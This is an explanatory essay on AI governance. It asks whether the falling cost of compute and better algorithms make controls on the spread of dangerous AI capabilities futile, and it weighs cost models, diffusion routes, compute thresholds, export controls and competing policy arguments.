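# Whether the falling cost of computing makes the spread of AI capabilities uncontrollable

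## What is getting cheaper, and what controlling access means

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of performance falls every year, because chips deliver more computation per dollar and researchers find methods that need less computation to reach the same result. An ability that only a few large companies can afford to build at first therefore becomes affordable for smaller firms and universities some years later, and eventually for individuals. People who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that guide how AI develops, disagree about what this means for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. Some conclude that any attempt to limit who has these abilities must soon fail. Others answer that limits can delay their spread long enough to be useful, or that governments could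 slow the fall in cost itself. They disagree partly about numbers and partly because "access" and "control" are loose terms. An actor can gain access in several ways, and control can mean anything from a permanent ban to a register of who has what.

### Training a model and running it

Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from the same period, took about a thousand times more, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper's 2025 version adds that GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in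 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

That assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also explains how developers use the compute. A model is a network of simple processing units, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the units. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and needs less compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

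A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money with every use. The difference can be huge. In Stanford's *DAWNBench*, a public contest in fast and cheap machine learning that ended in 2020, the lowest cost of training a good image classifier was $7.43, while classifying 10,000 images with a trained one cost less than a cent. Large language models cost much more to run than an image classifier, and newer "reasoning" models cost even more because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Some of the cost of a capability has therefore shifted from the developer, who pays for training, to the user, who pays to run the model.

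A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a current example, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked it in October 2026 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and lets customers send requests to the model.

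Distillation means training a smaller or later model on the outputs of a stronger one. The "student" learns to imitate the "teacher's" answers, which avoids much of the expense of learning from raw data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities that leading models already have, even when their weights are secret.

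### The cost of a fixed level of performance

Two quantities decide what it costs to train a model to a chosen level of performance. One is F, the number of operations that the best available method needs to reach that level. The other is H, the number of operations that one dollar buys, which is the price-performance of the hardware. The dollar cost C is the first divided by the second:

C = F / H

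Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so better algorithms lower F, while better and cheaper chips raise H. If F shrinks by a factor a each year and H grows by a factor h, the gains multiply and C falls by a factor of a × h. Pilz and colleagues describe the same relation from the investor's side. An investment of i dollars buys a budget of b operations, b = f_h(i), and the training method turns that budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Together, these give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve with time, so the same money buys more performance.

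Their paper reports that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of the task about 3.6-fold a year, halving it every six and a half months.

The usual example is training a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until its five best guesses include the right label for 93% of the test pictures. In 2017 the DAWNBench organisers' first entry took more than ten days on rented cloud machines and cost $1,112.64. By 2021 the cheapest run cost $4.59, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). The report puts the fall at a factor of 223, though its prices give about 242. Four years at the 3.6-fold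 rate would give a factor of about 160, so the example roughly fits the general trend.

Most of the fall between those two prices came in roughly the first year. Stanford DAWN listed a run at $12.60 in September 2018, on a chip that Google designed for machine learning. The price had fallen about 88-fold by then, and it fell less than threefold over the next three years. The organisers credited the early gains to a mix of hardware, software-framework and algorithmic changes. Much of the drop was probably a one-off, as contestants tuned a standard task for cost for the first time. The $5 also covers only the rent for a single run, using a method that others had already worked out. The example illustrates the cost relation clearly, but it is weak evidence for how steadily costs fall.

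A developer has to pay for engineers, data and many trial runs as well as compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training one model can cost far less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a statement from Anthropic that Willison (2025) posted on his blog.

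Algorithmic efficiency, F, is also hard to capture in a single number. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, defined algorithmic progress as the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach past capabilities, and most later work uses this definition. A related measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a single improvement cuts the compute needed to match the older method's result. This factor can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a new network design that saves about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP might give a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Where gains grow with scale in this way, a small actor benefits less from published advances than the headline rate implies.

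Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, and "capability" for the problems the model can solve in the world. A small gain in prediction may bring a sudden new skill or no noticeable change in what the model can do. The standard performance measure for language models, pretraining loss, tracks how well a model compresses text before post-training begins. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. A steady fall in the cost of reaching a given loss is therefore only a rough guide to when a particular dangerous skill will become cheap.

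The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen, but the cost of training frontier models has risen because developers spend more each year to build better ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the compute cost of training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level on the same budget.

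### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many other actors. The diffusion lag is the time between the capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability to a wider group, so a lag is meaningful only if that group is named. An actor outside the leading companies can obtain a capability in four ways, and the cost of training is a barrier to only one of them.

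| Route | Cost of training | Cost of running | Whose decision it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one's own model | The main barrier | Matters once the model exists | Mostly the actor's own |
| Download released weights | No barrier | The actor pays for the machines | The developer's, made once |
| Buy access | No barrier | The customer pays it through the price | The developer's, renewed for each customer |
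| Steal the weights | No barrier | The thief pays for the machines | The thief's, and the developer's on security |

Distillation falls between training and buying. The student's developer still pays for a training run, but it costs much less than the cost relation would give for a model built from scratch. The developer also needs a steady supply of the teacher's outputs. The owner of a closed teacher can try to cut off that supply, but nobody can do so if the teacher is open-weight.

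The main difference between releasing a model's weights and selling access is how much control the developer keeps afterwards. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, it gave up the ability to charge later for their use or to enforce safeguards on copies that others run. A company that sells access can refuse a customer or withdraw the service. Theft of the weights has the same effect as releasing them to one party. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. For such thieves, the developer's security matters far more than the price of chips.

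Cheaper training does affect these other routes indirectly, because it lets more companies build a model with some dangerous skill. If the number rises from three to thirty, it takes only one of the thirty to publish its model's weights. Anyone else who wants to use the model then has to pay only to run it, not to train it. A forecast based only on training costs can therefore overstate how long a capability will take to spread.

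### Four meanings of control

The most ambitious aim is permanent denial, which means that some actors never get the capability. A cost that keeps falling eventually drops below any fixed budget, so a high price cannot keep these actors out unless the cost stops falling in time. Otherwise, someone would have to keep them from getting enough chips indefinitely, and no developer could ever release or lose the weights of a model with the capability.

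**Delay.** A control can succeed at delay even if it fails at denial. Suppose that the cost of reaching a capability falls by a factor g each year, and that a control, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to an actor, makes the same training run k times as expensive for that actor. On a constant budget, the actor then gets there later by

ln k / ln g years.

At the historical rate of 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold handicap delays an actor by about 1.8 years, and a hundredfold handicap by about 3.6 years. Faster progress shortens the delay but never eliminates it, and no finite handicap makes it permanent. This calculation applies only to actors who train their own models, because those who steal or download a model avoid the cost of training it.

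The value of a year or two of delay depends on how people use it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between when a large developer first builds a capability and when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. The adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare before a new capability is widely available, for example by patching software or strengthening checks on laboratories. It can be shorter than the diffusion lag, because preparation starts only when somebody knows what the model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after the model is in wide use.

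**Conditions on use.** Companies can let people use a capability only under certain conditions. A company that sells access to a model can verify who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can do the same for customers who run their own models. They have already refused service in other fields, as when Amazon's cloud business dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Companies can enforce such conditions only while users depend on them for access to the model or the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes that controls on compute work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available. Governments can still attach conditions to other things that people need in order to misuse AI. For instance,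 companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, however cheap the AI advice behind them was.

A government may want to know which developers have which AI capabilities, even if it doesn't want to stop any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats this visibility as a separate benefit of overseeing compute, alongside deciding who gets it and enforcing rules. Some of the information comes from developers. Anthropic, for example, published figures on how it divides its compute, among other things, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Some comes through compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which law or policy might require a developer to report or test its model.

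Even as computing gets cheaper and older capabilities spread, a government can keep track of who is at the frontier, because the largest training runs still need very large clusters of chips, which are hard to hide. It will find it much harder to list everyone who holds a capability that was new three years ago, because better algorithms let later developers reach it while staying below the government's compute threshold. Some models never come near a threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that biological design tools like AlphaFold could help in making bioweapons, and AlphaFold's training took about a millionth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025.

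## The argument that governing access is futile

Some writers think that falling costs defeat more than compute thresholds. In their view, governments cannot decide for long who has any AI capability, because each one soon becomes too cheap to control. Their argument has four premises:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. This is an empirical claim about the past.
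2. The cost will go on falling. This is empirical too, but it is a forecast.
3. Cheap capabilities reach people whom no regulator can watch. This is also empirical, though it depends partly on what developers and governments choose to do.
4. Effort spent on defence and adaptation prevents more harm than the same effort spent on controls that will soon fail. This is partly an empirical estimate and partly a judgement about how much freedom and competition a control may cost.

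If costs keep falling and cheap capabilities reach people nobody can monitor, access controls will fail within a few years. They might still be worth having until then, so the advice to work on defence and adaptation instead also depends on premise 4. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They recommend it as a complement to controls, which they think become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

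### How strong the premises are

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the claim about costs in February 2025, when he wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example, in the passage that Willison reposted, was the price per token (a word or part of a word), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than tenfold a year. But this is the price of access, which the seller can still refuse, so a lower price makes control harder mainly when people can run their own copies.

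How soon a control fails also depends on how far the cost has to fall. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train at first, and a government worries about actors who can spend $10,000. The cost has to fall 10,000-fold, which takes four years if it falls tenfold a year, but a little over seven at the historical 3.6-fold yearly rate for image recognition. A start-up with $5 million would wait a little over two years at the slower rate. "Within a few years" is about right for small companies that train their own models, but too short for individuals.

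Individuals can download a model instead. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel mentions many reports that recent open-weight models are useful coding agents on modest consumer hardware and approach the closed frontier models of late 2025. He adds that a recent AI worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, apparently used a somewhat mediocre local model with sophisticated software around it. Fine-tuning a downloaded model typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

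The spread of cheap AI capabilities to unmonitored actors depends on policy as well as costs, because someone still has to release the weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) names three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, as the open-weight competition to OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks China's government has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. If Beijing stopped new releases, people would keep the models they already had but would probably get newer capabilities later.

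### Useless, or a poor main strategy

Few writers claim that access controls achieve nothing. According to Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the open-source community holds roughly that view, arguing that controls would be draconian and would not work, so governments should not try. Dean Ball comes close to it on compute thresholds. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that businesses treat compute as a cost and try to cut it. He says thresholds therefore "swim against the current of AI development" and give developers another reason to use less compute.

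Others want to put more emphasis on defense. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) accepts that export controls may slow competitors, but does not accept that they can keep up with a technology so cheap to copy. It recommends defensive AI, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags deviations, as an added pillar of US strategy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly puts more weight on whether defenders can harden and monitor the systems in use than on whether adversaries can ever get compute.

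Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people would try, and that society is not ready. But she disagrees that the answer is to keep such models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner reasons that policies can aim at two targets. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, whose developers governments can hope to find. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, which gets cheaper to achieve every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Stopping terrorist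 misuse means restricting a fixed capability, so she argues that controls become both more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer instead, which in her version starts when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI. Governments could use the time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment, though she offers these only as illustrations because she is not an expert in either field. The buffer gets longer if people recognise the danger earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a bioweapon, or if the capability spreads later. She therefore supports limited controls that delay wide release. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known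 pathogens.

Toner doesn't promise this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She thinks export controls could help limit who can build frontier-scale clusters, though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

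Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. As they use the term, it includes export controls, licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the technical knowledge is already widespread and that states and rich organisations can afford even frontier training. They add that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and that monitoring the data centres where training happens becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

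Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on falling costs. When many products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes them all, much as worms could spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on restriction is also poorly prepared when somebody leaks the weights. They therefore think that, with limited exceptions, such restrictions make AI risks worse in the long run. They prefer resilience, meaning work done in advance to limit the chance and severity of harm.

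They are more accommodating in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models and paid access follow the frontier closely. But they call US export controls on chips a modest intervention and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They object to making nonproliferation the main defence, because a single breakthrough in cheaper training could then cause instability.

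The remaining premise, premise 4, compares access controls with defence. The best evidence Narayanan and Kapoor give for defence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have long been free to everyone and far better than unaided humans, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has a weak record of providing. Both policies are therefore hard to carry out, and the case for premise 4 seems weaker than the case that controls erode.

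History gives some reason for pessimism about controls on software. The US government once restricted exports of encryption programs and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) finds that export controls have been far less successful for digital goods than for physical ones.

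*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later. Cody thinks the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards by then, so the government may also have got something it wanted.

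Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes a narrower argument, that compute thresholds "as currently implemented" are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. One of her examples, Aya 23 8B, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But parameter counts are only a loose guide to compute, because developers can use a great deal of compute to train a small model on more data. Her stronger argument is about gains made after training, which a threshold on training compute does not count. She cites an estimate that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning bring gains of 5 to 20 times.

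Fixed thresholds also catch a growing number of large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a moving threshold, under which regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several risk measures, with compute as at most one of them. This would help regulators keep up with the frontier, but an old capability that has become cheap could still drop out of the top group. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as one tool among many, which is closer to Hooker's position than the two papers' titles suggest.

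### The argument in equations

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small, fixed budget, will come close to the best models of the same date, as well as matching those of a few years before.

They start from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting text, to its training compute:

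L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute, not the dollar cost from the earlier relation. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The paper uses E = 1.7, A = 1070 and a = 0.155. Because the exponent a is so small, a developer needs almost 90 times the compute to halve the part of the loss above E.

Now take two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The poor developer's budget never changes. But hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the same money buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. The rich developer gets these gains too, and also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. If s is the shared growth factor, r the growth in the rich developer's spending and C₀ the starting compute, the gap in loss after t years is:

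gap = A·(sᵗ·C₀)^(−a) × (1 − r^(−a·t))

The part before the multiplication sign is the poor developer's distance from the floor E, and it shrinks towards zero. The bracket is the share of that distance that the rich developer's extra money has removed, and it can never exceed 1. However much the rich developer spends, its lead therefore cannot be larger than the poor developer's distance from the floor. With the authors' values, the equations give these results:

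| Years since the start | Rich developer's budget | Gap in loss | Year in which the poor developer matches the rich developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 9.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 19 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 29 |

The gap peaks about 3.3 years after the starting budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model, whatever the size of that budget. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017. With the smaller exponent from an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

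The gap closes faster for people who only run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year. A user who can run a model ten times larger gets the benefit of about 100 times the training compute, because developers who use compute efficiently train larger models on proportionally more data. Someone with a fixed budget for running models therefore catches up with the frontier quickly, as long as somebody supplies the models.

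The data fit this part of the theory better than the part about training. Among commercial models, those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best in performance. With parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looks constant or even growing, but the paper calls those data inconclusive.

Their policy conclusion is milder than "futile" and supports changing the controls as much as abandoning them. They describe a "governance window" in which large developers have a big lead, regulators can target them, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely. Small groups can also accumulate power during this window. After it closes, they think restricting total compute may not be enough. Governments would then have to expand monitoring drastically or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

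Some people hope that defenders with the best models can stay ahead of attackers with older ones, and Toner thinks this can work to some extent. Convergence would also weaken this defence, because the best models would be barely better than cheap ones.

### What the loss gap leaves out

A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues cite figures in which loss fell by only about 16% between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from 5.16 to 4.36. Yet in *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord describes GPT-3's text as qualitatively superior, with signs of concepts that were beyond GPT-2.

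Gundlach and colleagues answer that benchmark scores should converge too. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores opens and then closes. The rich developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps, where one mistake spoils the result. On a hypothetical 50-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about 60% of the time, while one that gets 95% right succeeds about 8%. If both error rates fell to a tenth of their original level, the success rates would rise to 95% and 78%. The gap on this task would shrink, but people can always give the better model longer tasks.

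As the authors concede, the answer is weaker for contests, where a slight edge can decide who wins. Altman raises a related problem in his essay, where he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. If that were literally true, a leading developer whose budget kept growing faster than its rival's would widen its lead by the same amount every year. For many kinds of misuse, though, the size of the gap hardly matters. Someone who needs a particular skill to make a weapon needs a model that has it, however far ahead the most advanced models are.

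For such fixed skills, the delay in years matters more, and the equations support futility less than the paper's title suggests. The gap in loss widens and then closes, but the delay keeps growing throughout. The poor developer matches the rich developer's year-10 model only in year 19. In the equations, better algorithms help large and small developers equally. If they help large developers more, the delay would be longer.

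The reply is that followers usually copy the leader rather than work alone. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a leading lab pulls ahead with each new method, then others reverse-engineer it, helped by distillation. The time open models take to catch up with the first closed model that used the new method has halved with each generation. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. So the gap reopens, but copying closes it much faster than a fixed training budget would.

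Reinforcement learning, whose gains do not show up in pretraining loss, is a deeper problem for the equations. In this kind of training, a developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all models approaching the same fixed body of human text, and they are uncertain whether convergence will hold when models learn from their own attempts. Such models can acquire skills that the text does not contain, and the floor E does not limit those skills.

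They offer a partial reply for models that improve by computing longer before they answer. If that extra computation only substitutes for training compute, as one earlier analysis proposed, it has the same diminishing returns. That doesn't settle what happens when reinforcement learning teaches new skills. The short lags of 2026 suggest that followers can acquire many of these skills anyway, but probably more because of copying than because of diminishing returns. Developers and governments can restrict copying to some extent.

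## The argument that controls buy useful time

Other writers accept that controls on access will eventually fail but think they are still worth having. In their view, a few developers will have each new dangerous capability to themselves for a while, and governments can use that time to learn about it and prepare. Pilz and colleagues make the most careful case for this. In their model, falling costs let small developers catch up with old capabilities and also help the largest developers reach new ones.

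### One shift, two effects

The model is easiest to understand as a graph, with a developer's training spending on the horizontal axis and the resulting AI's performance on the vertical axis. The curve slopes upward because spending more improves performance. When chips or algorithms improve, the curve shifts up and to the left. A given level of performance then costs less to reach, which is the access effect, and a given budget produces better performance, which is the performance effect.

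Pilz and colleagues follow three types of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, can pay for substantial training runs but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small groups. They assume that each actor keeps the same budget throughout, benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and uses only models it has trained itself. They also assume that a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

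The paper gives no budgets or years for this scenario. As an example, suppose that training a model with X initially costs $300 million, that the three actors have $100 million, $10 million and $10,000, and that the cost falls 3.6-fold a year, the historical rate for image recognition.

| Date in the model | Years from the start | Cost of training a model with X | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
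| t = 0 | 0 | $300 million | Nobody |
| t = 1 | 0.9 | $100 million | The large investor |
| t = 2 | 2.7 | $10 million | The secondary actor too |
| t = 3 | 8.0 | $10,000 | Everyone, including the individual |

Pilz and colleagues draw three conclusions. Large investors discover new capabilities first, because the cost falls within the largest budgets first. Access then widens as the cost falls within smaller budgets. But the large investor stays ahead, because a bigger budget buys more performance at any given time. By the time the individual can train a model with X for $10,000, the large investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $3 trillion at the start. How much better the large investor's model is depends on how steeply performance still rises with more computing, and in the equations of *Meek Models* that advantage eventually shrinks.

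In the example, the secondary actor gets X 1.8 years after the large investor, and the individual gets it 7.2 years after.

In the longer version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption that budgets stay constant and let the leaders' budgets grow fastest. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A growing budget lets a leader reach X sooner without changing the date for everyone else, so its head start gets longer. The longer version also accounts for leaders keeping some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which are probably cheaper for them to use than for outsiders.

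A more important assumption is that actors use only models they have trained themselves. Without it, the head start is shorter, because others can use a leader's model as soon as the leader releases its weights. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise frontier developers to share weights only with responsible researchers.

### What governments could do with a head start

If dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few large developers, a government can look for them there. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require these developers to test for them and share what they learn. They also want governments to oversee the largest computing clusters. Officials who can cut off a cluster could quickly stop a harmful large-scale deployment.

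Stronger models could also help with defence. A company with the best model could use it to find and fix security holes before attackers with weaker models find them, or to detect disinformation automatically. Pilz and colleagues see practical obstacles, though. Companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them. Some security tools would need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human. A system that protects people from manipulation might have to monitor their private conversations.

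Pilz and colleagues are also cautious about pauses. Frontier developers could agree to stop when they meet a capability that is too dangerous, but this works only while few actors can build it. During a long pause, more actors gain the ability to build it through the access effect, and stopping them might take worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even these measures would give full control.

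### Why compute is the input to govern

All these policies require a government to know who can train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, argues that compute is the best input to monitor because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

First, compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 were as large as the kind used to train GPT-4. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two people can't use a chip's full capacity at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did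 about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced kinds. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The paper rates each input, and the finished model, on these properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
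| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column helps explain why the authors want to regulate development as well as use. A few chips can run a copy of a finished model, so officials would struggle to find every copy, but they can find the cluster that trained the model. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and several of the authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of industry bias "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper.

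The paper acknowledges that these properties could weaken. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Developers may learn to split one training run across many smaller sites. Cutting a country off from chips also gives it a reason to build its own supply chain. One part of the existing supply chain has already become less concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips when the paper came out, but in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that their combined computing power equals that of two million H100s.

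Heim and colleagues, like Toner, distinguish the frontier from a fixed capability. They think falling costs do limited damage to oversight of the frontier as long as more compute keeps giving better results. The two sides differ over how much safety a government gains by watching the frontier.

### Why spending rises as training gets cheaper

Watching the frontier works only if training frontier models stays expensive. If developers responded to better algorithms by spending less, the largest clusters would shrink and many more companies could match the leaders. Some commentators expected this in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute.

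Epoch AI argued the opposite, noting that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold even as the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year. It argued that better algorithms make a huge training run more worthwhile, because the same compute yields a better model. Most of DeepSeek's changes to the design of V3 should also improve much larger models. Epoch AI also argued that businesses buy more AI as it gets cheaper, because it can replace other things they pay for, above all human labour.

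Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it. The essay rejects this as a general law, because greater efficiency usually reduces energy use today. The outcome depends on how readily people substitute the cheaper good for others, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above one, AI's share of total spending rises as its price falls.

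Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computing kept getting cheaper. The same could happen to AI once nearly everyone has a model that is good enough for routine tasks. The essay predicts that AI will avoid this because it could do so much of the work people do. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times what the country spends on computing hardware.

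Spending on AI has grown even as efficiency improved, so greater efficiency does not always reduce spending. Efficiency may not have caused the growth, however, because investors were also responding to new products. Demand for AI computing had not saturated by late 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion.

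The fact that frontier AI stays expensive helps the case for oversight less than it first seems to, because the world also has a growing number of AI chips that the leading labs don't use. Epoch AI estimates that the top labs, including Anthropic, xAI and those inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that watched only those labs would therefore probably miss most of it, although the labs' share may grow in the next few years.

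### Scharre's projections and what happened

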